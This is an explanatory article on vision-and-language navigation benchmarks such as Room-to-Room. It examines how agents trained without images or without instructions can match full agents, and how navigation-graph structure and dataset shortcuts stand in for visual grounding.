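# Language-only and Vision-only Agents in Vision-and-Language Navigation: Dataset Shortcuts and the Test of Grounding

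## The navigation task and the information an agent receives

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), a computer program called an agent follows written directions through an environment that it perceives in images. Researchers use the task to test whether a program can connect language with sight and movement, as a household robot would have to if told to go to the kitchen and wait by the kettle. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the benchmark discussed here, Room-to-Room (R2R), which is built from photographs of real buildings.

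Within two years of the benchmark's release, researchers found that agents given the directions but no images could match agents given both, and sometimes beat them, in unfamiliar buildings. An agent without images ought to fail such a test. Explaining the result requires knowing exactly what the agent receives at each step, because removing the images removes less information than it seems to.

### One episode of Room-to-Room

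The buildings come from Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramic photographs from 90 houses, apartments, hotels, offices and churches. Each panorama shows everything around one fixed spot, called a viewpoint, and the viewpoints lie about 2.25 metres apart. Anderson and colleagues linked two viewpoints wherever a robot could travel between them. They traced straight lines through a 3D model of the building to find obstacles, dropped links longer than 5 metres, then checked by hand for windows and mirrors missing from the model. The resulting navigation graph consists of a building's fixed set of viewpoints and the permitted moves between them. On average, a graph has 117 viewpoints and a viewpoint has about four neighbours.

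In one episode from the dataset, the directions begin with "Go up the stairs and turn right", continue past a bathroom and end next to a bed. The agent starts with this text, the panorama at its first viewpoint and the neighbouring viewpoints it can move to. Each time it moves, a new panorama and a new set of neighbours replace the old ones. The correct route takes four to six moves, but the agent gets no signal when it reaches the end. It has to select a stop action, which ends the episode whether or not it has reached the bed.

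The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal, measured along the graph. Three metres allows an error of about one viewpoint, and since every route is at least 5 metres long, an agent that stops immediately always fails. The path does not affect the score, because many directions do not specify one, so the score does not show why the agent stopped where it did.

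Anderson and colleagues made the routes by sampling start and goal points, mostly in different rooms, and taking the shortest path between them. This gave 7,189 paths with an average length of 10 metres. Crowd workers wrote three sets of directions for each path, 21,567 in all, with an average of 29 words. For the staircase route, one worker named the bathroom, while another mentioned only the stairs, a doorway and the bedroom. How much an agent needs to recognise therefore varies between sets of directions, even for the same path.

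| Split | Buildings | Sets of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 61 | 14,025 |
| Validation, seen buildings | the same 61 | 1,020 |
| Validation, unseen buildings | 11 others | 2,349 |
| Test, unseen buildings | 18 others | 4,173 |

An agent can benefit from having learned what a particular staircase looks like only in seen buildings. Analysts of R2R work with the validation splits mainly because they allow a comparison between seen and unseen buildings. The test split has no seen counterpart, and its goal locations are not public.

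People who followed the directions in the simulator succeeded in 86.4% of test episodes. Anderson and colleagues tested an agent that ignored both the text and the images, turning to a random heading and taking five steps forward. It still succeeded in 13.2% of test episodes and 16.3% of episodes in the unseen validation buildings. Their best trained agent succeeded in 38.6% of episodes in seen buildings but only 21.8% in unseen ones, 5.5 percentage points above the random agent.

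Scores have since risen. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 85% on the test split, about the human level. *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reached 81.5% on R2R-CE, which uses the same directions in continuous 3D space, where the agent takes small steps and turns. The first single-input results concern much weaker agents than these.

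### The standard agent of 2018 and 2019

The agents of that period share an encoder-decoder design, in which an encoder network reads the directions and a decoder network produces the moves one at a time. Both are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence item by item and carry a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. The encoder produces one vector for each word in the directions, representing that word in the context of the words before it.

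A separate network, already trained to classify photographs, converts each image into a vector of visual features. This network stays fixed while the agent trains.

In the original agent, the decoder received only the view straight ahead and chose among six actions: turn left, turn right, tilt up, tilt down, go forward and stop. In *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) gave it the whole panorama and let it choose directly among the neighbouring viewpoints. With these two changes alone, success in unseen buildings rose from 19.9% to 31.2%. Because both were made at once, some of the gain may come from the wider view and some from the simpler choice. Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) observe in *Beyond the Nav-Graph* that nearly all later work adopted panoramas.

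In the Speaker-Follower design, the panorama consists of 36 views, with twelve headings at each of three elevations. The vector for each view combines its visual features with four numbers that give its direction (the sine and cosine of its heading and of its elevation). Each permitted move has a vector, u_j, built the same way, and the stop action has a vector of zeros.

The decoder compares its hidden state with all 36 view vectors and computes a weight for each. The weights sum to one, and the weighted average of the views becomes the decoder's visual input. This weighting is known as attention. The visual input and the previous action update the hidden state. The decoder next applies attention to the word vectors, so that "turn right" can weigh heavily at the top of the stairs and "bed" near the end. Finally it combines the hidden state with the weighted words into a vector s_t and scores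 every permitted move j:

y_j = (A s_t) · (B u_j)

p_j = exp(y_j) / Σ_k exp(y_k)

Here A and B are learned matrices, and the second line turns the scores into probabilities. A move scores highly when its vector fits the current state and the current part of the text. That vector has a directional part as well as a visual one, so exits to the left and right have different vectors even when the visual features are all zero.

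Ma, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation*, changed the order of these operations. Their decoder computes both kinds of attention from the previous hidden state and takes in the weighted words, the weighted views and the previous action together. They also added a component that estimates how much of the route is complete. Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Looking?*, later trained these two designs without images.

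The agent is trained to imitate the shortest path to the goal. At each step the correct action, a*, is the next move on that path, and the loss is −log p(a*), which is small when the agent gives the correct move a high probability. The agent's next move during training is chosen by either teacher forcing or student forcing. Suppose that at the top of the stairs the agent gives probability 0.7 to an exit on the left and 0.3 to the correct exit on the right. Under teacher forcing, the loss penalises the error but the agent still moves right, so it only visits viewpoints on the correct route. Under student forcing, the agent samples its move from its own probabilities. It goes left seven times in ten, and the correct action there is the one that leads back towards the bed.

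With teacher forcing, the agent never sees in training the kinds of places it reaches after a wrong turn, and at test time nobody corrects it. Student forcing covers such places but takes longer to train. It is feasible because a computer can find the shortest path to the goal from any viewpoint in the graph. In Anderson and colleagues' experiments, student forcing raised success from 27.1% to 38.6% in seen buildings and from 19.6% to 21.8% in unseen ones. Researchers still use the idea. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) describes an R2R-CE agent that also learns from places it reached by its own choices.

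### Four sources of information

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, summarised the agent's decision at step t in one formula:

a_t = M(V_t, L, a_(t-1); W)

M is the trained model, a_t is the action it selects at step t, V_t is the images at that step, L is the directions, a_(t-1) is the previous action, and W is the list of available moves. The paper describes W as "minimally sensed" information about the world, such as the fact that a wall blocks the agent from going forward.

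The previous action helps an agent predict the next one. On the R2R training routes, an agent that has just turned right seldom turns left immediately afterwards. The routes also have similar lengths, and the hidden state retains some information about earlier steps, so the decoder can learn roughly how long a route lasts and when to stop.

Thomason and colleagues measured how much an input contributes by replacing it with zeros, leaving the architecture and the number of parameters unchanged. A single-input agent is trained and tested with either the images or the instructions replaced in this way. The non-visual agent computes M(0, L, a_(t-1); W), and the no-instruction agent computes M(V_t, 0, a_(t-1); W).

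W stays in both formulas because an agent needs a list of moves to choose from. The usual name "language-only agent" is therefore misleading, because such an agent has the directions, its own previous action and the route structure, meaning whatever information the graph provides without images about which moves are open at each stop and in which directions.

How much information W contains depends on the agent's design. With the original six actions, W includes little more than whether the way ahead is free. With panoramic agents, it includes the number of exits and the bearing of each. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes each candidate move with an image, a heading relative to the agent and a travel distance. Without the images, the input would still include, for example, that one exit is 2 metres straight ahead and another is 90 degrees to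 the right, which is enough to follow the instruction "turn right". The graph supplies this information in both seen and unseen buildings.

### Grounding, shortcuts and what images add

Grounding means connecting words to the things, places or movements they refer to. Hu and colleagues point out that a single set of directions may require several kinds of grounding. "Stop at the door" refers to a visible object, whereas "turn right" may need only the geometry of the route. A non-visual agent that takes the right-hand exit because the directions include a right turn has grounded those words, but it has no way to ground "bathroom".

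A shortcut is a regularity in a dataset that lets an agent act correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, an agent might stop after five moves because most routes are about that long, whether or not it sees a bed. Thomason and colleagues place their work in a line of research on models that fit unintended correlations and so bypass the grounding that the experimenters thought necessary. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes the reverse problem in robot arms, using the term "visual shortcuts" for visual features that a robot's control model relies on instead of the instruction.

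Whether relying on the list of exits is a shortcut depends on what R2R is supposed to test. If it is supposed to test how well an agent follows directions, the exits are legitimate evidence, and people use them too. But junctions where the text and the exits are enough to determine the move don't test whether an agent can connect words to what it sees, if that is the benchmark's purpose.

Information theory offers a way to say how often this happens. The entropy H of an action is the average uncertainty about it, in bits, and conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once other things are known. What the images add is the conditional mutual information

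I(a; V | L, W) = H(a | L, W) − H(a | V, L, W)

where a is the correct action and, for brevity, W includes the earlier actions as well as the open moves. At the top of the stairs, with "turn right" as the current direction:

- One exit on the right: the text and the route structure fix the move, and the images add 0 bits.
- Two equally likely exits on the right, only one of which visibly leads past a bathroom: the images add 1 bit.

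With base-2 logarithms, the lowest average loss any predictor can reach equals the conditional entropy, so removing the images raises that minimum by exactly I. *APT* (2026) applies the same argument to robot arms, with the roles of image and instruction swapped. If the camera image almost determines the instruction, the instruction adds at most a small amount of information ε, and a policy that never receives the instruction can come within ε of the lowest achievable loss. Training therefore does little to make a policy learn the language.

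In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-arm model on camera images alone and tested it on the four parts of LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. In three parts, each scene goes with a single task, and the model succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of trials, against 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% with the instruction. In the fourth part, the same scene fits several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, and success fell to 9.8%, against 97.4% with the instruction. The same method could therefore look nearly perfect or incapable without language, depending on whether the data made language necessary.

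Images can matter a lot to success even when the average value of I is low. On a route with five decisions, the text and the exits might completely settle four and leave the fifth an even choice between two doors. The images then add only 0.2 bits per decision on average. But if the wrong door always leads away from the goal, an otherwise perfect agent succeeds every time with images and half the time without them.

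What an agent learns from the images can also differ from what they contain. Conditional mutual information is a property of the data and is never negative, since an ideal agent could ignore an input that did not help. So if a trained agent does worse with images than without them, the cause must be what it learned. If agents with and without images do equally well, the benchmark may seldom require sight, or it may often require sight and the full agent may have failed to learn to use it. The two success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

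## What happened when one input was removed

If success on R2R depended on recognising things like bathrooms and beds, an agent without images should do little better than a random walk. Two groups tested this on different agents. Thomason and colleagues presented their results in June 2019, and Hu and colleagues presented theirs that July. The agents without images matched or beat full agents of the same design only in unseen buildings, and only under some training methods.

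### Replacing an input with zeros

Both groups replaced the missing input with zeros during training and testing, and compared the result with the full agent. This kept the architecture and number of parameters the same, so neither could explain a difference in score.

However, the weights applied to the missing input no longer have any effect. Take a layer that computes Mx + b, where x holds the visual features, M is a matrix of learned weights and b is a learned constant. If x is always zero, the output is always b, whatever M contains. The gradient for M is proportional to x, so it is also zero, and the training examples never change M. A non-visual agent has as many parameters as the full agent, but it can use fewer of them to fit the training data.

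For the comparison to be fair, the missing input must be replaced with zeros during training as well as at test time. An agent trained with images but tested without them receives input unlike anything in its training. It may fail for that reason alone, even where the directions and the route structure would have been enough for it to succeed.

Some researchers still remove an input without retraining the model, which takes less compute. *Lost on Campus* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, reports that Qwen3.5-27B did substantially better on its diagnostic questions with the images than from the text alone. So this model was not simply guessing from the wording, though another model trained on the text alone might still learn to do so.

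Retraining is also limited, because it measures how much an agent of a given design can learn from the remaining inputs, not which inputs the full agent relies on once trained. A full agent may depend heavily on images even if it could have learned to do without them.

Thomason and colleagues also trained an agent with both inputs zeroed, so it had only its previous action and the list of open moves. Many earlier papers had removed either the language or the images. Thomason and colleagues recommended that new work report both removals, because every input was informative in their experiments, even the record of the agent's own actions.

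### The original agent

For R2R, Thomason and colleagues took the agent that came with the benchmark, which sees one forward view at a time and has six actions. They compared their single-input agents with the scores that Anderson and colleagues had published for the full agent and the random walk. These are the success rates on the validation splits, in per cent:

| Agent | Teacher forcing, seen | Teacher forcing, unseen | Student forcing, seen | Student forcing, unseen |
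|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 27.1 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 21.8 |
| Directions only | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Images only | 21.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| Action history only | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Random walk (no training) | 15.9 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

With teacher forcing, where the agent follows only the correct route during training, the directions-only agent beat the full agent in unseen buildings by 2.5 points, or about 59 of 2,349 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, so the lead is roughly twice what chance alone would typically produce. The true uncertainty is larger because three sets of directions share each route and a second training run would produce somewhat different agents. The lead is therefore weak evidence that images harmed performance, but much better evidence that they helped this agent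 little or not at all in new buildings.

The images did help in seen buildings, adding 4.1 points. The directions-only agent scored almost the same in seen and new buildings, whereas the full agent scored 7.5 points lower in new ones.

In unseen buildings, the other two single-input agents did about as well as a random walk, which scored 16.3%. The images-only agent scored 16.6%, and the agent given only its action history scored 17.1%. The full agent, which had every input, beat the random walk by only 3.3 points.

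The order reversed under student forcing, in which agents trained along moves they sampled themselves. The full agent reached 21.8% in unseen buildings, while the directions-only agent reached only 13.9%. Thomason and colleagues suggest that more exploration and more training may have helped the full agent align visual input with the directions, and so generalise in a way it could not with teacher forcing.

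The figures support only part of that explanation. Switching from teacher forcing to student forcing raised the full agent's score in unseen buildings by 2.2 points and lowered the directions-only agent's by 8.2. Most of the reversal therefore comes from the directions-only agent's drop, which left it below a random walk. The action-history agent fell even further, to 3.2%.

A likely reason is that student forcing gives these agents targets they cannot predict. Along a correct route, the next action follows fairly regular patterns. After a wrong turn, the correct action depends on where the agent is, and an agent without images can hardly tell where that is. Neither the directions nor its past actions describe the way back.

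The reversal disappears when each agent gets the training method that suits it better. The best directions-only agent succeeded in 22.1% of unseen episodes and the best full agent in 21.8%, a difference of about seven episodes, so this comparison gives little evidence that vision helped.

### Two stronger agents

The original agent was weak, and a stronger one might have made better use of its images. Hu and colleagues tested Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring, two panoramic designs that had held the best published results on R2R. They set the visual features to zero but kept the numbers that give each exit's direction, so their non-visual agents had more information about the route structure than the original agent did.

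They trained the visual agents themselves, under the same conditions as the non-visual ones. This makes for a cleaner comparison than one with published scores. The results, again in per cent, were:

| Agent and training method | Seen, non-visual | Seen, visual | Unseen, non-visual | Unseen, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, student forcing | 29.7 | 53.3 | 31.7 | 29.0 |
| Speaker-Follower, teacher forcing | 34.1 | 40.4 | 35.2 | 29.0 |
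| Self-Monitoring, student forcing | 36.1 | 62.8 | 39.7 | 40.5 |
| Self-Monitoring, teacher forcing | 34.3 | 44.0 | 32.2 | 32.8 |

In unseen buildings, the non-visual Speaker-Follower agent scored higher than the visual one under both training methods, by 2.7 and 6.2 points. The larger difference is more than four standard errors by the same rough calculation as before, so variation between episodes is unlikely to explain it. The Self-Monitoring agents were effectively tied, with the visual agent ahead by 0.8 points in one case and 0.6 in the other, both less than one standard error.

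Student forcing lowered the non-visual Speaker-Follower agent's score by 3.5 points and raised the non-visual Self-Monitoring agent's by 7.5. The collapse that Thomason and colleagues recorded in the original agent therefore isn't a general effect of student forcing on non-visual agents. A plausible reason for the difference is that a panoramic agent receives the bearing of every exit, even when it has strayed from the route. Hu and colleagues similarly guess that, for the Speaker-Follower agent, following correct routes in training better preserves the geometry that a non-visual agent has to match to the instructions.

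In seen buildings, by contrast, the images added 23.6 and 26.7 points with student forcing, and 6.3 and 9.7 with teacher forcing. The agents learned a great deal from their images, but most of it did not help in other buildings.

The non-visual agents also provide a control for the difficulty of the unseen buildings. The visual agents scored between 11 and 24 points lower in unseen buildings than in seen ones, but three of the four non-visual agents scored slightly higher in the unseen buildings, and the fourth lost only 2.1 points. The routes and directions there cannot be much harder, so the visual agents' losses must come mainly from what they learned to do with the images. *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2020) traces the gap to low-level visual appearance.

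The way Hu and colleagues chose training snapshots may have worked against the visual agents. For each agent, they kept the snapshot that scored best in buildings seen during training. Anderson and colleagues had found that success in unseen buildings levels off early while success in the training buildings keeps rising, so this rule tends to select late snapshots that are closely fitted to the training buildings. Snapshots chosen for their scores in unseen buildings might have done better there.

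Hu and colleagues also tested only the core of each system. They trained without extra machine-written directions, let the agent take its highest-scoring move at each step rather than search over whole routes, and left out the part of the Self-Monitoring agent that estimates progress. Krantz and colleagues list the complete Self-Monitoring system at 47% in the unseen validation buildings, compared with 40.5% for the version tested here. The missing parts could have widened the gap in favour of agents that use images, although some, such as the search, might have helped a non-visual agent just as much.

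### How far the R2R result reaches

The two studies made six comparisons between a full agent and its non-visual counterpart. In seen buildings, the full agent did better in all six. In unseen buildings, the non-visual agent did better in three, the full agent did clearly better in one, and two were ties. The studies established that, for several agents from 2018 and 2019, images brought no measurable benefit in unseen buildings, and that the Speaker-Follower design did worse with them. They did not establish that agents in general do better without images.

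Removing the directions, by contrast, lowered the agent's score in all four of the comparisons that Thomason and colleagues made on R2R. The images-only agent came closest to the full agent in unseen buildings with teacher forcing, where it trailed by 3.0 points, but the full agent was itself barely above chance there. On one of the question-answering benchmarks in the same paper, an images-only agent scored slightly higher than the full agent.

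These results all come from agents with low success rates. The best non-visual agent in either study succeeded in about 40% of unseen episodes, while people succeed in 86.4% of test episodes. Agents have since closed most of that gap. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) reports 81% for its own agent and 78% for the strongest earlier agent that had no training on the benchmark, both on a subset of 100 R2R-CE episodes. Agents with and without images that tie at 40% would not necessarily tie at 80%, because the episodes that the weaker agents failed may be the ones that require vision, for example to find a bathroom.

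A non-visual agent's score sets a lower limit on how much of a benchmark can be solved without sight. The non-visual version of the Self-Monitoring agent reached the goal in 39.7% of unseen episodes using only the text and the route structure. Some of those successes were luck, since a random walk succeeds in 16.3%. If a later visual agent scores 60%, a good part of that could still come from episodes that require no visual recognition, and researchers need a non-visual agent of the same design to find out how much.

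### The same test with dialogue

Other researchers soon ran the test on new benchmarks. The benchmark closest to R2R, introduced in *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2019), uses the same kind of simulator and 83 of the 90 Matterport3D houses. It contains 2,050 conversations in which one person looked for a room containing a certain object and could ask another person for help. The helper could see the next five moves of the shortest path and described them. An agent had to continue the search using the conversation so far, and was scored by how many metres closer it got to the goal.

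In the first R2R results, full agents trained with teacher forcing had done worse than single-input ones, so the team trained every agent with student forcing and varied the target instead. Some agents learned to go where the helper's five-move path ended, and others to go where the human searcher went next, which was often further. A mixed target used the searcher's path when it passed through the end of the helper's path, and the helper's path otherwise.

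In the unseen test houses, the full agent with mixed targets advanced 2.35 metres, compared with 1.74 for the images-only agent and 1.40 for the language-only agent. Both differences were statistically significant. But with the helper's path as the target, the language-only agent did better than the full agent, with 1.51 metres against 1.25 in the test houses and 1.68 against 1.23 in the unseen validation houses.

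The result may depend on how much of the route the conversation describes. The helper's answer describes roughly the five moves in the helper's path, so an agent whose target ends there can get most of what it needs from the text. The searcher often continued past that point, using intuition about house layouts, and the conversation doesn't describe those extra steps. If this explanation is right, whether images seem necessary depends partly on how far the target extends beyond the route described in the text, even when the houses, conversations and agent design are the same.

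Images alone helped far more in seen houses. With mixed targets, the images-only agent advanced 5.72 metres, close to the full agent's 5.92, while the language-only agent advanced 1.58. The researchers attribute this to memory: an agent with images can recognise a house from training and head for places that were goals before. Strong images-only results in seen houses are not by themselves a sign of grounding either.

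### Room-Across-Room

Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020) built *Room-Across-Room* to avoid some of the regularities that agents could exploit in R2R. It uses the same buildings and navigation graphs but different routes, and has 126,000 sets of directions in English, Hindi and Telugu. The routes average 14.9 metres and eight moves and vary far more in length than R2R's, and 44.5% of them are not the shortest way to the goal. In a sample that the researchers annotated by hand, the US English directions referred to things in the scene 8.3 times on average, compared with 3.7 for R2R.

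They zeroed each input in training and testing, as Thomason and colleagues had advised, and measured success in the unseen validation buildings:

| Agent | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 22.2 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| Directions only | 16.0 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Images only | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The full agent's success rate was 5 to 6.2 points higher than that of the directions-only agent in every language. The images-only agent did no better than picking a random heading and going straight, which succeeds in 8.0% of episodes. The full agent also stayed closer to the described route, which matters more here than in R2R because many routes are indirect. On a measure of similarity between the agent's path and the described route, where 100 is a perfect match, the full agent scored about 39 in each language, compared with 31 to 33 for directions only and 16.5 for images only.

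Images clearly helped on this benchmark in unfamiliar buildings. Still, the directions-only agent succeeded 72% to 78% as often as the full agent, even though the dataset's designers had tried to make visual information matter. Ku and colleagues point out that phrases such as "turn left" and "go upstairs" still have meaning on the navigation graph for an agent that sees nothing.

The whole change can't be credited to the dataset, because the agent was different too. Its image network had learned from pairs of pictures and captions rather than from classified photographs alone, which had noticeably improved results in preliminary experiments. Its training was half imitation and half reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for staying near the correct path. Any of these differences could have made images more useful in new buildings, and their effects can't be separated from the dataset's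 without running the same agent on R2R with its images zeroed. The test also used a single agent for all three languages. Separate agents for each language did better, at 26.1%, 29.6% and 29.8%, but the researchers report no single-input versions of those.

### Household tasks

A non-visual agent faces a harder problem when it has to handle objects. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of 25,743 written directives for tasks in simulated kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. Demonstrations average 50 steps. To pick up the mug, the agent has to choose the right action and mark the mug's pixels in its camera image.

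In seen rooms, the basic full agent completed 2.4% of validation tasks, and the agents without images or without language completed none. The researchers also measured the share of each task's conditions, such as having the mug clean at the end, that an agent fulfilled. The full agent scored 9.4%, the agent without images 5.7% and the agent without language 5.9%. The agent without images fulfilled some conditions by following simple movement instructions and memorising where objects such as microwaves tend to appear in the picture.

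Shridhar and colleagues conclude that the tasks require both inputs. Their results for whole tasks in unseen rooms cannot support this, because every agent failed almost all of them. The full agent completed 0.1% of the tasks and the others completed none. The partial scores were 6.8% with both inputs, 6.8% without images and 6.5% without language. When all agents score this low, removing an input can have little measurable effect, so the equal partial scores with and without images also don't show that this is another benchmark on which vision adds nothing.

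A separate experiment on parts of tasks gives better evidence. The agent was moved through the correct steps up to a certain point and then attempted the next part alone, for example reaching the potato or slicing it. Without images, agents scored below 2% on all eight kinds of part. Without language, they averaged 59% in seen rooms and 30% in unseen ones, compared with 67% and 45% for the full agent.

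Removing language hurt some parts of the task much more than others. In unseen rooms, the success rate for switching an appliance on or off fell from 54% to 4%, but the rate for heating something fell only from 88% to 86%. An agent already standing at a microwave with food in hand hardly needs an instruction to heat it. Averaging over all the parts makes language look moderately useful and obscures these differences.

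ALFRED also shows that training on correct demonstrations isn't enough to make a non-visual agent competitive. Student forcing was impractical there because some mistakes are irreversible. If a task needs a whole apple and the agent slices the only one, no correct next action exists. So all the agents learned from demonstrations alone, much as in the R2R experiment that the directions-only agent had won, but the agents without images still failed.

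### With and without a navigation graph

Agents in ALFRED move in small steps and can bump into walls, with no list of exits to choose from. When a benchmark provides such a list, images can matter surprisingly little. In *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas*, Schumann and Riezler (2022) trained agents to follow directions through a graph of street panoramas in Manhattan and tested them in a separate part of it. They averaged every result over ten training runs, which was not done for the 2019 R2R tables. Most of the gain in unfamiliar streets came from features of the graph, such as the number of streets meeting at the current point, and images played a very minor role.

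Krantz and colleagues kept R2R's directions but removed its graph to make R2R-CE. In unseen buildings, their basic agent succeeded in 20% of episodes with all its inputs, 17% without the directions, and 0% with neither colour images nor depth measurements. They believe that depth lets an agent learn early to move without collisions, and that an agent without it hardly gets as far as learning to follow directions.

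## How route structure replaces sight

The best non-visual agents reached the goal in about 40% of R2R episodes in new buildings, so the instructions and the navigation graph must contain much of the information an agent needs. Hu and colleagues give the example "turn left at the couch". If the graph lets the agent turn left in only one place, it can follow this instruction without seeing the couch.

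### One exit on the left, then two

Suppose a non-visual agent stands at a viewpoint where it can move straight ahead, 90 degrees to the left, or back the way it came. It still receives the sine of each move's heading. If headings increase clockwise from straight ahead, the sine is −1 for the left exit and 0 for the other two. To choose the left exit, the agent only needs to have learned that "left" goes with a negative sine. Unlike the appearance of a couch, that rule is the same in every building.

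If there is another exit 60 degrees to the left, with the couch beside it, both exits fit the word "left", since the sine of the new exit's angle is −0.87. A non-visual agent may prefer the 90-degree exit because sharp left turns were more common in training, but nothing in its input connects either exit with a couch. To use that clue, the agent needs both the image and the ability to recognise the couch in it.

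The same difficulty arises when the left exits are at different viewpoints. If a hallway has a door on the left at each of three viewpoints, "turn left" fits all three doors, and the agent has to see the couch to know where to turn.

The graph also helps with some phrases that seem to require sight. A non-visual agent told to "Go up the stairs" can find them by their slope, because it receives the elevation of each move. If the next viewpoint is 2 metres away horizontally and 1 metre higher, the move points upwards at about 27 degrees, while moves across a level floor have an elevation near zero. Hu and colleagues also mention the instruction "go straight for 5 meters and stop", which an agent can follow by counting moves. Since viewpoints are about 2.25 metres apart, two moves straight ahead take the agent about 4.5 metres, close enough to count as a success.

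Some R2R directions contain little besides the structure of the route. For one route through an office building, a crowd worker recruited by Anderson and colleagues told the agent to leave the room, take a left and "Go into the first room on your left". Two other workers described the same route but gave its endpoint as office 359, which an agent can identify only by sight.

### A five-move route

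This invented route shows how these clues combine: "Turn left out of the bedroom. Walk down the hallway and turn right at the painting. Go up the stairs and stop by the piano." In this table, every bearing is measured from the direction the agent is facing.

| Move | Open moves | Words that apply | Moves that fit the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, ahead, behind | turn left | left |
| 2 | ahead, right, behind | walk down the hallway | ahead |
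| 3 | ahead, left, right, behind | turn right at the painting | ahead, right |
| 4 | ahead and up, left, right, behind | go up the stairs | ahead and up |
| 5 | ahead, right, behind and down | stop by the piano | ahead, right |

The correct third move is to the right, and the correct fifth move is straight ahead. An agent that chose randomly among the open moves would get all five right once in 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 432 attempts on average. The words and bearings leave only 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 combinations, which reduces the uncertainty from about 8.8 bits to 2. The agent needs the images only to resolve those 2 bits.

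The scoring rule makes the task even easier, because an agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. If the top of the stairs is 2.25 metres from the goal, the agent can stop there after four moves and succeed. Only the third move is uncertain, because the agent could go right immediately or continue ahead in case the painting is further along. If it chooses at random, it succeeds half the time without identifying the painting or the piano.

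If the hallway ended at the third viewpoint, the agent could no longer move ahead, so it would succeed every time. The same instruction can therefore require sight in one building and not in another.

The route structure can also reveal a mistake. If the agent walks past the painting and the next viewpoint has no upward exit, "go up the stairs" matches none of the available moves. An agent trained with student forcing could learn to turn back at such points.

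The number of exits in this example is realistic, since R2R viewpoints have about four neighbours on average. R2R routes are shortest paths, so they never double back, and an agent that has made no mistakes can always rule out the viewpoint it has just left, leaving about three neighbours.

Real episodes are also harder than this example because the agent has to work out which part of the text applies at each viewpoint, whereas the table matches each phrase to a move. One phrase may cover three moves along a hallway, and the agent may pass two of the landmarks in the text in a single move. Mistakes in this matching are one reason non-visual agents fail more often than the example suggests.

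### What the graph supplies

Krantz and colleagues identify three things that the navigation graph gives every agent: a known layout, faultless movement and an exact position.

The layout gives the agent the connections between spots, even in a building it has never visited, so its options never include moving into walls or furniture. Many systems also let the agent pick a direction in the panorama and then "snap" that choice to the nearest neighbouring viewpoint, so an agent that aims 20 degrees to one side of a doorway still goes through it.

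Movement between viewpoints never fails. A single move can take the agent several metres and around minor obstacles, and Krantz and colleagues compare this to teleportation because a new panorama replaces the old one. Small errors in position therefore cannot build up for a non-visual agent. After five correct choices, it is exactly where it should be on the route, rather than half a metre away and up against a door frame.

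The agent also always has its exact location and heading. Most systems use them to describe each move precisely, for example as 30 degrees west and 1.12 metres forward. A person walking through a dark house would soon lose track of which way they were facing and follow "turn right" to the wrong place, but an agent on the graph doesn't have this problem.

Krantz and colleagues conclude that the graph reduces navigation to "visually-guided graph search". Without images, the agent can still use text to guide its search of the graph, which is far easier than navigating without images or a graph.

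One defence of the graph is that a robot could get the same help from existing technology, such as mapping software and short-range path planners. Krantz and colleagues agree that a language-guided agent might reasonably choose the next stopping point and leave the movement to another system. But they object that these systems make errors, which an agent trained on a perfect graph never learns to handle.

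Experience with physical robots supports the objection. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents trained on graphs could guide a real robot if the researchers had first mapped the building and annotated a graph of it. Performance dropped sharply without the map and graph.

### Removing the graph

Krantz and colleagues built R2R-CE by moving the R2R routes from photographs into 3D reconstructions of the same buildings. The agent can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop. Its one forward-facing camera provides a colour image and a depth image, which records the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. The agent does not receive its location or heading.

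A route in R2R-CE takes 55.88 actions on average, compared with four to six moves in R2R. On R2R's graph, "turn left and enter the hallway" might be a single choice. In R2R-CE, the agent has to keep turning until it faces the hallway, then walk through the entrance without hitting the wall. About 23% of the R2R routes could not be converted, for example because the reconstruction had a hole in it or because someone had moved a chair between scans.

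Krantz and colleagues then trained versions of their simplest agent with different inputs removed. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Agent | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 25 | 20 |
| No colour images | 24 | 17 |
| No depth images | 3 | 4 |
| Neither colour nor depth | 0 | 0 |
| No directions | 18 | 17 |
| Random actions (no training) | 2 | 3 |
| Random heading, then straight ahead (no training) | 4 | 3 |

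The last row shows how much the graph helps even an agent that ignores all its inputs. A similar agent succeeds in 16.3% of episodes on the R2R graph. In R2R-CE, it takes 37 steps forward, which would cover 9.25 metres in open space, but obstacles limit it to 3.7 metres on average.

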